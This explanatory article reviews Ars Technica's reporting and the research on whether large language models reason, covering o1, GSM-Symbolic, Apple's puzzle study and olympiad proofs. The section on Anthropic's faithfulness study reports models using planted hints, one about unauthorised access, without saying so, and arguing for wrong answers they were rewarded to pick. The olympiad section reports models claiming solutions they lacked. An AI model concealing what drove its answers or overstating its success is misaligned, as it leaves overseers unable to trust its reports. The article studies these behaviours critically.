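# Ars Technica's coverage of research on the limits of LLM reasoning

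## Ars Technica's reports and the term "simulated reasoning"

Ken Fisher and Jon Stokes founded the technology and science news site Ars Technica in 1998, and Condé Nast has owned it since 2008. Between September 2024 and August 2025, the site ran a series of reports on whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reason their way to an answer or only produce text that looks like reasoning. Kyle Orland, the site's senior gaming editor, and Benj Edwards, its senior AI reporter at the time, wrote most of the series. The site dismissed Edwards in early 2026 over fabricated quotes in an unrelated story, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026).

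The main reports, by date:

- 12 September 2024: Edwards, *OpenAI's new "reasoning" AI models are here*, on the launch of OpenAI's o1.
- October 2024: Orland, *Apple study exposes deep cracks in LLMs' "reasoning" capabilities*, on GSM-Symbolic, a test in which Apple researchers altered school mathematics problems.
- 25 April 2025: Edwards, *New study shows why simulated reasoning AI models don't yet live up*, on attempts at proofs from the US Mathematical Olympiad.
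- 11 June 2025: Edwards, *New Apple study challenges whether AI models truly "reason" through problems*, on "The Illusion of Thinking", a study with puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi.
- August 2025: Orland, *LLMs' "simulated reasoning" abilities are a "brittle mirage," researchers find*, on small models that researchers trained for the purpose.

The models in these reports are obsolete. OpenAI has retired o1-preview, according to a note it later added to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), its technical post on o1. In May 2026 a newer OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics, which prompted Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The scores from 2024 and 2025 are out of date, but the argument over what to call the process that produced them continues.

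### Language models, chains of thought and o1

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. To write an answer, the program predicts one token, adds it to the text so far, and predicts again from the longer text. Most LLMs of 2024 had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" because they processed the word as a few tokens, not as ten letters.

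Intermediate steps can change a model's final answer because the model predicts each token from all the text so far, including what it has written itself. For example, a model that has written down a subtotal can use it to work out the total. In 2022 researchers found that LLMs did better on simple logic and mathematics problems if the user showed them worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. The intermediate text is called a chain of thought. Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described o1 as a specialised extension of this prompting technique.

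A reasoning model is an LLM trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers, even when not prompted to. In reinforcement learning, the developer has the model attempt many problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can score the attempts by checking whether a final answer matches the key or whether code runs.

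OpenAI published little about how it scored o1's attempts, but it did describe the outcome. During training, o1 learned to use its chain of thought to break hard steps into simpler ones, correct mistakes, and switch to another approach when the first was failing. Its accuracy on a mathematics contest rose with the amount of reinforcement learning and with the computation used for each answer. OpenAI plotted both on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computation.

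OpenAI showed users a model-written summary instead of the chain of thought itself, and gave two main reasons. It hoped to monitor the raw chains for signs of manipulation, which meant not training the model on what to write in them, and it wanted to protect its competitive advantage. Willison, who builds software on such models, objected that developers were paying for tokens they could not read.

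### The launch report and its figures

Edwards wrote his report on launch day, before he could try the models. He repeated OpenAI's headline scores of 83 percent on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13 percent for the earlier GPT-4o, and the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. He credited both scores to o1-preview, the model that customers could use that day, but they belonged to a stronger model that OpenAI had not released. The company's launch post, *Introducing OpenAI o1-preview* (2024), attributed them to "the next model update", in wording that a reader could easily miss, and the technical post explained the difference.

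| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 (then unreleased) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, commonest of 64 answers | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| Codeforces percentile | 11 | 62 | 89 |

The exam was the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose problems have whole-number answers. OpenAI called it a "qualifying exam" for the international olympiad, which was generous, since it leads to the US olympiad, which in turn leads to the international one. The 83 percent score also depended on sampling 64 answers to each problem and taking the most common. On a single try, the unreleased o1 got 74 percent and the model on sale got 45 percent. Even the lower score is almost five times GPT-4o's, which still suggests a real advance.

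Edwards did warn his readers about benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. He called them unreliable and easy to game, and noted that MIT researchers had found some of OpenAI's earlier claims about GPT-4 wrong or exaggerated. He also reported early users' experiences. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, had given o1-preview eight crossword clues. After 108 seconds it had every answer right, but it had also made up a clue that Mollick never supplied. Even Joanne Jang, an OpenAI product manager, was telling people not to expect a miracle. Edwards's general caution was sound, but the report's most important error was a simpler one about which model had taken the exam.

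The last part of the report discussed the word "reasoning". Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had written that an AI system processes and runs predictions but does not think, and that to suggest otherwise was "cheap snake oil". His objection applies however well the models perform. Willison, whose complaint was milder, had trouble defining "reasoning" for LLMs and asked for a prompt that existing models failed and the new one passed, so that the term would have something to refer to. After o1 came out, he wrote on his own site that he still disliked the word but thought it did "an adequate job" of conveying the problem the models were meant to solve.

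### What "simulated" is supposed to convey

Ars Technica uses its own term, "simulated reasoning", for the way models such as o3 work through a problem before responding. Its December 2024 report *OpenAI announces o3 and o3-mini, its next simulated reasoning models* introduced the phrase almost in passing, as something "you might call" this process. Edwards defined the term in his April 2025 olympiad report. He explained that "simulated" means the models do not necessarily reason by the same techniques as humans, not that they do not reason at all. He added that human reasoning is itself hard to define.

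In June, he shifted his emphasis from how the models work to where they fail. Edwards (2025), in *With the launch of o3-pro, let's talk about what AI "reasoning" actually does*, wrote that the industry uses "reasoning" to mean spending more computing time on a problem, and that the models simulate a human style of reasoning but may give different results than human reasoning does on novel problems. The article calls them "pattern-matching marvels", where pattern matching means answering by resemblance to training examples instead of by applying a general rule. But Edwards also argued that pattern matching and reasoning don't necessarily exclude each other, because nobody can explain human reasoning mechanically.

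The industry's term is "reasoning model", Apple's researchers used "large reasoning model" in "The Illusion of Thinking", and Ars Technica uses "simulated reasoning model". All three refer to the same class of system, which includes o1, o3, DeepSeek's R1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, and there is no technical difference between them. The August 2025 headline stretched Ars Technica's term by applying "simulated reasoning" to LLMs in general, based on a study of small models built for an experiment.

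It is harder to say whether the added word is neutral. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1976) gave the classic warning about such naming in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*. He wrote that a programmer who names a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is "merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, the programmer first of all. McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. He suggested calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that it carries out some part of understanding. Mitchell (2021) applied the warning to contemporary AI in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. She acknowledged the usual defence that experts know these words are only shorthand, but answered that the words still mislead the public and the press and can influence how experts see their own systems.

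By that standard, "reasoning model" is a wishful mnemonic, because the name already includes the ability in dispute. A news site that puts "simulated" in front of it is taking McDermott's advice, at least in part. But "simulated" ordinarily means "not real", as in simulated leather, so a reader who sees it in a headline without Edwards's definition from April will probably conclude that the models do not reason. That also prejudges the question, in the opposite direction. A neutral name, like McDermott's G0034, would only describe the training, as in "a model trained to write a chain of thought before answering".

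Other outlets also used the term without preserving its definition. Techzine's *Transparency in AI reasoning process falls short*, which drew on Ars Technica's coverage, adopted the term without the caveat. Computing's *AI models are hiding their reasoning on purpose* described simulated reasoning models as "designed to use logic in their outputs", which is nearly the opposite of what Edwards meant.

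The opposite objection is that "simulated" makes no sense when applied to reasoning. Unlike a simulated storm, which produces no rain, simulated addition produces a real sum. Likewise, a proof without gaps is a proof whatever wrote it, and anyone can check it without knowing its source. On this view, a model that produces such proofs is reasoning, and "simulated" adds no meaningful qualification. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI expressed a similar view to Quanta Magazine, saying that the model behind the May 2026 result was reasoning "like a human would" and that discussing what models can do is more productive than discounting how they do it.

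This seems right about the answers but less certain about how the models reach them. Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute found reasoning models scoring well on visual puzzles by using surface features that had little to do with the concept being tested, and such shortcuts may fail on the next puzzle. A correct answer to a multiple-choice question is therefore weaker evidence of reasoning than a long new proof, because a model is much more likely to reach it by luck or a shortcut. Edwards's April definition holds either way because it describes only a technique. But a run of correct proofs does rule out taking "simulated" to mean "sham", as readers are likely to do.

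### Whether the written steps report what produced the answer

A model's chain of thought shows how it got its answer only if the chain is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the answer. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports a test of this faithfulness by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Ars Technica covered the study on 10 April 2025, a week after it appeared, under the headline *Researchers concerned to find AI models hiding their true "reasoning" processes*.

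The researchers gave two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. Some hints were right and others deliberately wrong. Some were innocuous, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. Others were meant to be troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system and could decide for itself whether to use the answer it found there. In one example, Claude chose D without a hint but C when the researchers added fake metadata pointing to C. The hint had evidently changed its answer, so a faithful chain of thought would have mentioned it, but Claude's did not.

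Across all types of hint, Claude mentioned the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it had used it, and R1 did so in 39 percent. For the class of hints that included the unauthorised access, the figures were 41 percent for Claude and 19 percent for R1. The unfaithful chains were on average substantially longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Chains tended to be less faithful on harder questions.

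Anthropic's team then tried to make Claude's chain of thought more faithful by training it on difficult mathematics and coding problems, on the theory that a model that needs its chain of thought to solve a problem will reveal more of its actual reasoning there. Faithfulness at first rose by a relative 63 percent on one set of questions and 41 percent on another, then levelled off at 28 and 20 percent. In a final experiment, the researchers rewarded models for picking wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in more than 99 percent of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned using the hint less than 2 percent of the time. They often used the chain of thought to argue at length that the wrong answer was right.

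The 25 percent figure covers only hints planted in quizzes, so it does not mean that three quarters of what Claude wrote about its reasoning was false. Anthropic's researchers pointed out that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without a chain of thought, and that on harder tasks a model might have to write out its real reasoning. The experiment measured omission and could not detect an intent to conceal, so "hiding", the verb in the Ars Technica headline and in Anthropic's own summary, overstates the result. Ars Technica was right that the study did not cover OpenAI's o1 and o3, but its explanation, that those models obscure the accuracy of their thought process, was muddled. Outsiders could not test those models' chains of thought because OpenAI withheld the raw text.

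Results from other studies vary with the set-up. In its survey of earlier work, *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that one team found three reasoning models, including R1, substantially more faithful than ordinary LLMs, though the team used only hints that exploited a model's tendency to agree with the user. Both findings can be true, since reasoning models may disclose their use of hints more often than ordinary LLMs do and still usually leave it out.

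Hint experiments look for influences on a model's answer that its chain of thought leaves out. Researchers can also alter or delete parts of the chain to see whether the answer changes, and Quanta Magazine covered several such studies in July 2026. A team from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, found in 2025 that between 30 and 60 percent of the steps in the chains of leading open models had minimal causal effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely hurt performance. Researchers at New York University showed in 2024 that strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought. Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct chains with wrong or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of accuracy on a formal reasoning task. When the laboratory trained a model only on correct chains,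 the model still sometimes wrote an invalid chain before reaching a correct solution.

Kambhampati hypothesizes that the tokens help the model retrieve something useful from its training, much as a person mumbles to jog a memory, and that their meaning is incidental. The deletion experiments fit this hypothesis, but they fit equally well with the model reasoning internally and writing down an untidy, partly redundant version. They are evidence against treating the chain of thought as a transcript, but they do not establish whether the model reasoned at all. It is also unclear how far the results apply to the strongest systems, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. For the 2026 proof, OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another of its models.

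## Pattern matching and altered problems

Kyle Orland presents much the same argument in his Ars Technica reports on Apple's GSM-Symbolic study (October 2024) and on the "brittle mirage" study (August 2025). It depends on a contrast between formal reasoning and pattern matching. Formal reasoning applies a general rule to whatever values a problem supplies, so anyone who knows how to total a bill can total any bill, whoever is paying. Pattern matching relies on resemblance to training examples, but it isn't limited to reciting memorised text. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) accept that models can match abstract sequences of steps as well as words. They reserve the term "logical reasoning" for using logical steps to reach a novel goal.

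On familiar problems both methods give the same answer. To separate them, a test has to alter a problem so that the rule still applies but the resemblance is weaker. The argument then runs:

1. Changes that make no difference to the logic of a problem make no difference to a reasoner's answer.
2. Such changes do alter the answers of LLMs.
3. Therefore LLMs do not reason.

The conclusion follows, but the first premise is too strong, because people who can reason also make mistakes. A pupil who understands percentages may still miscopy a figure. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses a distinction from cognitive science between competence, the underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. Failing one test does not prove that the capacity is absent. Mirzadeh's team wrote that they would not expect so much variation from a schoolchild with genuine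 mathematical understanding, but they tested no schoolchildren. A more defensible premise would be that irrelevant changes affect a reasoner much less than a pattern matcher. The argument then depends on how far and why the models' scores fall.

### Fifty versions of each school problem

Apple's researchers started from GSM8K, a popular benchmark of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only the four basic arithmetic operations. The questions are public, so they may have been in models' training data (data contamination). In one problem, Sophie's nephew has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. Sophie buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The researchers turned this problem into a template by replacing Sophie, the nephew and the numbers with variables,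 while requiring that the toys still add up to the total.

The researchers made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and filled in each one 50 times, producing 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in each prompt. For the 22 models in the paper's chart, average scores were 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points lower on the new sets than on GSM8K. Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

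Orland reported GPT-4o's scores of 95.2 and 94.9 percent, the smallest drop on the chart. But 95.2 percent was its score on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions. It scored 95.0 percent on the 100 questions behind the templates, so the drop from the same questions is only 0.1 points. Compared on those 100 questions, o1-mini's small loss becomes a gain, from 93.0 to 94.5 percent. The drops are larger for Gemma2-9b, a small open model from Google, which fell from 87.0 to 79.1 percent, and for o1-preview, which fell from 96.0 to 92.7 percent.

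The researchers also changed names and numbers separately. Changing only the names is the clearest test of the argument, since a name cannot make a sum harder. The paper plots this comparison for six models. On average, five did slightly better with new names than with the originals, and the sixth did 0.6 points worse. Mehrdad Farajtabar, the paper's senior author, wrote on X that changing names "can alter results by ~10%!" That figure can only describe the spread between individual test sets, because the averages hardly changed.

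### How much variation chance produces

Chance alone can produce gaps of 10 or 15 points between test sets. Suppose a model has a 90 percent chance of answering any question correctly. Its score on 100 questions then has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3 points. Among 50 such scores, the highest and lowest typically differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or some 13 points. The spread is smaller if the questions differ in difficulty. A model that always solves 80 of them and has an even chance on each of the other 20 also averages 90 percent, but its scores have a standard deviation of only about 2.2 points and a typical range of about 10.

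*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2024) compared Apple's results with this kind of chance variation and found that the models' scores varied, if anything, less than expected. Phi-3.5-mini, the model with the 15-point gap, averaged 82.1 percent. Its scores had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with the 3.8 expected from chance.

The spread shows that the models solved some problems with one set of numbers and failed them with another, as people do when they make slips. A model that always solved the same 90 templates and always failed the other ten would get the same score on every set. But the spread adds little to what the error rate already shows, because errors scattered over the questions are enough to produce it. The same applies to Apple's finding that scores varied more on versions with extra clauses, because those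 versions are harder and chance variation grows as accuracy falls towards 50 percent.

Apple's researchers slightly softened their wording between the preprint and the version for the 2025 ICLR conference. In a preprint passage that Ivanova and colleagues quote, they wrote that all models show "a significant variance" and called it "noteworthy" that the variation occurs at all. For the conference version, they replaced "significant" with "non-negligible" and "noteworthy" with "interesting". They kept the abstract's hypothesis that current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

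### Whether the averages really fell

The fall in the averages is better evidence than the spread, but analysts disagree about how many models it affected. The conference version added a significance test and reported that the new scores differed from the original score for nearly every model, with GPT-4o and Llama3-8b as exceptions. That test treats the original score as exact, but the score comes from a single set of 100 questions and varies by chance just as the scores on the 50 new sets do. GPT-4o-mini's original 95 percent is only 1.6 standard deviations above its average on the new sets, which is not very unusual, yet Apple's test gives a p-value below 0.001.

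Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new questions, while one did significantly better. Two of those four results look doubtful. In Apple's table, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-7b have identical scores on the new questions, as do those of Llama3-8b, although the versions differ widely on the original questions. This suggests a copying error. Across all the models, Ivanova's team found weak evidence of a general decline. They had only total scores, which makes real differences harder to detect.

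Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, got better data by rerunning 20 of the open models. An original question and its 50 variants share much of their difficulty, and the statistical model accounted for this. They found a significant change in eight of the 20 models.

Even a real fall in accuracy may not be a failure of reasoning, because the new sums are harder. Sophie's template draws the total number of toys from between 100 and 500 (originally 62) and the number of bouncy balls from between 85 and 200 (originally 14), so it cannot reproduce the original question. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this template right 82.1 percent of the time, compared with 86.6 percent if the numbers were closer to the originals. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall,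 though it comes from one template. Apple's researchers maintain in the conference version of their paper that the ranges are close to those in GSM8K, but Długosz and colleagues checked the full set and found that the numbers are systematically larger. Once they allowed for this, the fall was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Solving a word problem means turning the text into operations and then carrying them out, and Ivanova's team count only the first step as reasoning. That seems fair here, since Apple's researchers say they meant to assess logic, not arithmetic. But harder arithmetic cannot fully explain the lower scores, because Phi-3-medium still scored 89 percent when only the numbers changed and fell to 82.5 percent when the names changed too.

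To look for other causes, Długosz and colleagues had the eight models answer in different formats. Phi-2's deficit disappeared when it could write a short Python program to do the arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the worked examples listed the known quantities before solving the problem, which suggests that it had been mixing up what each number referred to. Gemma2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which the researchers found no explanation except patterns learned in training. The researchers inferred these causes from the models' behaviour, and all the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters. Still, Apple's explanation may be right for some small models and wrong for others with the same drop in score.

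### The kiwi problem

Errors on Apple's other test, GSM-NoOp, are much harder to attribute to chance or faulty arithmetic. The researchers added to each problem a statement that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In their example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Oliver has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five smaller ones and answered 185.

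The extra sentence lowered every model's accuracy, from a drop of 17.5 points for o1-preview to 65.7 points for Phi-3-mini. GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1 percent. Ivanova and colleagues, who were sceptical of the other results, found this drop significant for every model. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem without the extra sentence raised Llama3-8b's accuracy only from 18.6 to 19.6 percent, but raised the weaker Mistral-7b's from 16.2 to 62.5 percent. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models convert statements into operations without understanding them. For instance, models often multiplied when a problem mentioned a discount, whatever the context.

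A more charitable reading is that the models assumed the sentence was there for a reason, since school word problems seldom contain numbers that the solver should ignore. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of this idea with GPT-4o and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its NoOp questions, so the testers had Claude Opus 4.6 write new distracting sentences, of which 945 were usable. On these, accuracy fell about as far as in Apple's study. The testers then had GPT-5.5 remove every sentence that a reasonable solver might take into account, such as one in which officials reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers. On the remaining 117 questions, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero.

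This is good evidence that many such sentences are ambiguous, but the filter is partly circular, because the testers used a language model to decide which sentences were relevant, and the error under study is a model treating an irrelevant sentence as relevant. GPT-5.5 kept 12 percent of the questions and a second model kept 36 percent, though the drop disappeared with either filter. The result is also of little use for judging progress since 2024, because the retest included the version of GPT-4o that was current when Apple's paper came out, and it passed the filtered test too. Ambiguity doesn't excuse the kiwi answer either, since the question was how many kiwis Oliver had, and small ones count.

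### Marcus's case for symbols

In *LLMs don't do formal reasoning*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the NoOp result "particularly damning" and tied it to an argument he has made since 1998. He argues that standard neural networks cannot reliably extrapolate beyond their training examples because they lack symbol manipulation, the ability to represent knowledge as variables and apply operations that work for any value of those variables, as in algebra or an ordinary computer program. He pointed out that LLMs make illegal moves in chess and, unlike calculators, get worse at multiplication as the numbers get longer. He favors neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic machinery, and considers it "likely a necessary condition" for progress.

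Marcus is right that a system applying an explicit rule would not get worse in this way. But a decline with size does not by itself show that the rule is missing, since people who know the rule for long multiplication also fail when the numbers get long enough. Apple's data are mixed on this point. When the researchers added two clauses to each problem (such as extra pricing rules for a phone call), Gemma2-9b's accuracy fell from 79.1 to 41.8 percent, but o1-preview's rose slightly, from 92.7 to 94.0 percent.

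Phi-2's recovery when it wrote programs supports both sides. The network translated the problems into variables and operations, which Marcus doubted it could do reliably. A conventional interpreter then did the calculation, and Marcus recommends roughly this division of labour.

### Small models and letter puzzles

Researchers outside the companies don't know exactly what data a commercial LLM was trained on, so they can't be sure that a test problem is new to it. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this difficulty by training models from scratch on data they generated. Their system, DataAlchemy, has two basic operations on strings of letters. One moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Problems combine two operations, and the chain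 of thought is the intermediate string. For example, shifting each letter and then moving the first letter to the end gives APPLE → NCCYR → CCYRN.

The models got the whole chain right 100 percent of the time on combinations they had trained on. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, which moves the first letter twice. Accuracy was 0.01 percent, even though the models had seen this operation as both a first and a second step. They wrote the correct intermediate string and then a wrong answer, apparently because they continued with a familiar combination. When trained on one order of the two operations and tested on the other, the models wrote the wrong intermediate string but always reached the right answer, since both orders turn APPLE into CCYRN.

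Models also failed when the length or format of the input changed. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic*, models trained on four-letter strings added or removed letters to make strings of other lengths fit the usual pattern, and adding meaningless tokens to the prompt was enough to disrupt them. The researchers concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution.

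The experiment shows that a model can produce flawless chains of thought without having learned a rule it can recombine. This is a useful result that a study of commercial models could not have established so cleanly, but it may not carry over to them. Training on only a few kinds of letter puzzle does little to push a model toward a general method, whereas a large LLM has been trained on countless combinations of operations. The small models also learned by imitating worked solutions, not through the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. A revised version of the paper partly answers the objection about size. It adds models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and existing ones of up to 14 billion, and reports the same dependence on training data.

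Zhao and colleagues also offer a theorem, which shows less than it may seem to. It puts a ceiling on a model's average error on new problems:

error on new problems ≤ error in training + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as training data grows

Here B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the new problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (the same distribution) to 1 (no overlap). A higher ceiling allows more error but does not mean that more will occur. With no overlap, the ceiling is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error, so the theorem does not show whether a model will fail or succeed on entirely new problems.

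Another finding can be interpreted either way. When the researchers added a tiny share of the unseen combinations to the training data, about 0.015 percent, the models quickly learned to handle them. The researchers say this only widens the range of familiar data. But a model that needs so few examples must already have learned most of what the new combinations require.

The paper's real-world example is a Google Gemini model that correctly reasoned that 1776 was a leap year, then concluded that the United States was founded in a normal year. When The Decoder tried the question on newer models in August 2025, GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered correctly, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash did not.

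### Reliability in 2026

Trick questions no longer separate people from the best models as they did in 2024. SimpleBench is a set of more than 200 questions about everyday situations, many with a catch in the wording. Its website used to carry the claim that ordinary people beat every model. That claim is now crossed out, along with the 81.9 percent scored by Claude Fable, the top model at the time. The human baseline is 83.7 percent, from only nine participants.

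Altering easy problems still exposes errors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google benchmark, tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some of that drop would occur even if errors were random, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get four answers in a row right only about 89 percent of the time. Among all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

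So the second premise of the argument is still true of the best models, but their errors have become rare. Most also have little to do with the logic of a problem. Kelly and colleagues found that 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, in tasks such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. A model that miscounts the mugs may have misperceived the picture but reasoned correctly about what it perceived. Extra reasoning before the answer helped far less on visual tasks than on text.

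## Reasoning over many steps: olympiad proofs and puzzles

The problems in GSM-Symbolic take only a few steps each. In April and June 2025 Edwards reported on two studies of much longer work, one on olympiad proofs and one on puzzles that can take thousands of moves. Reasoning models did badly in both, and Edwards treated the results as consistent with each other. But a model can fail on a long problem for at least three reasons:

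- It has no general method, or only one that works on cases like those in its training data.
- It has a sound method but slips while carrying it out.
- It runs out of room for the answer, or stops working through the steps because there are so many.

Only failing to find a method is direct evidence against a model's ability to reason. Slips and unfinished answers make a model unreliable, which may matter just as much to its users, but people who can reason also make slips and leave answers unfinished.

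### Olympiad proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models the six problems of the 2025 US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release, so the solutions were very unlikely to be in the training data. Unlike the AIME, this olympiad requires full proofs. Each model tried each problem four times. The four judges had experience of national olympiad teams or their final selection rounds. Two of them marked each solution out of seven points, for a maximum of 42 across the six problems.

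Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10.3 points, or about 25 percent. No other model released before the contest reached 5 percent, and o3-mini came last with 0.9 points. A later version of the paper adds three newer models, and the best of them, an updated DeepSeek-R1, scored 30 percent. All three were released after the contest, so their training data may have included the solutions. Edwards pointed out this risk for two of them. The four best models earned most of their points on problems 1 and 4, the two easiest. No model averaged more than 0.6 points out of seven on any of the other four problems.

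The judges classified the first error in each failed solution. The most common errors were in logic, such as steps that did not follow or were left unjustified. o3-mini often dismissed essential steps as "trivial". Other solutions rested on unproven assumptions or took a hopeless approach, and models often repeated the same wrong strategy in all four attempts. The judges found the algebra and arithmetic generally strong, except in the original R1. Output length is an unlikely cause of the failures, since a proof takes up a few pages and several of the models had 64,000 tokens to work with.

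The models almost always claimed to have solved the problems. They also graded proofs poorly, even when given a marking scheme and a correct solution. o3-mini gave QwQ, an open model from the Chinese developer Qwen, 23.8 points for work that the human judges scored at 1.2.

Some of the errors appear to come from the models' training. During reinforcement learning, models usually put the final answer in a box so that a program can find and score it. On problem 5, QwQ worked out that all even numbers met the condition, then boxed only the number 2. Models also checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern always held, which is a good way to find a numerical answer but doesn't prove it. The study is therefore good evidence that these models lacked a dependable method for writing proofs, but weaker evidence that LLMs cannot acquire one, because the training had rewarded final answers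 rather than proofs.

### Four puzzles of adjustable size

For *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple chose puzzles they could make harder by adding pieces without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg as a spare. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place it on a smaller one. In checker jumping, red and blue counters on a line must swap places. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In blocks world, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

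The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 with V3, its ordinary counterpart. They took 25 samples per model at each size, and a simulator checked every move. The results fell into three regimes:

1. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models often found the solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones.
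2. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better.
3. On large puzzles, both kinds fell to about zero, which the researchers call accuracy collapse.

Near the collapse, the reasoning models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the two lead authors, told Marcus that this experiment and the models' recorded thoughts showed that their process was "not logical and intelligent" (quoted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*).

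### What slips can explain

To move n disks, a solver moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, for a total of 2ⁿ − 1. If every move has the same independent probability p of being right, the probability of a perfect solution is p raised to the power 2ⁿ − 1.

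| Disks | Moves | Success at 99.9% per move | Success at 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.003% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% | about 0 |

A model that has learned the method and gets 99 percent of its moves right will complete the ten-disk puzzle about once in 29,000 attempts. So a drop to zero accuracy does not by itself show that a model hasn't learned the method.

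But if models slipped at a constant rate, their accuracy would fall more gradually than Apple found. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the seven-disk puzzle a little less than 80 percent of the time and the eight-disk puzzle almost never. Eight disks take about twice as many moves as seven, so at a constant error rate, 80 percent success on seven would mean about 64 percent on eight. The first mistake in a failed eight-disk attempt would also come near move 120 on average, but it typically came around move 40 or 50. On 12 disks Claude failed before move 50, although it had got past move 100 on ten. Its error rate per move evidently rose with the size of the puzzle, which suggests that it was working differently on the larger ones.

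Apple's researchers revised the paper in November 2025 and added a test of whether random sampling caused the errors. Models normally choose each token partly at random. R1 collapsed at eight disks when the researchers turned this randomness off, but with it on, R1 solved 18 percent of the eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. Sampling therefore did not cause the collapse, but slips still could have, because a model can make mistakes even without randomness.

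### Limits on length and effort

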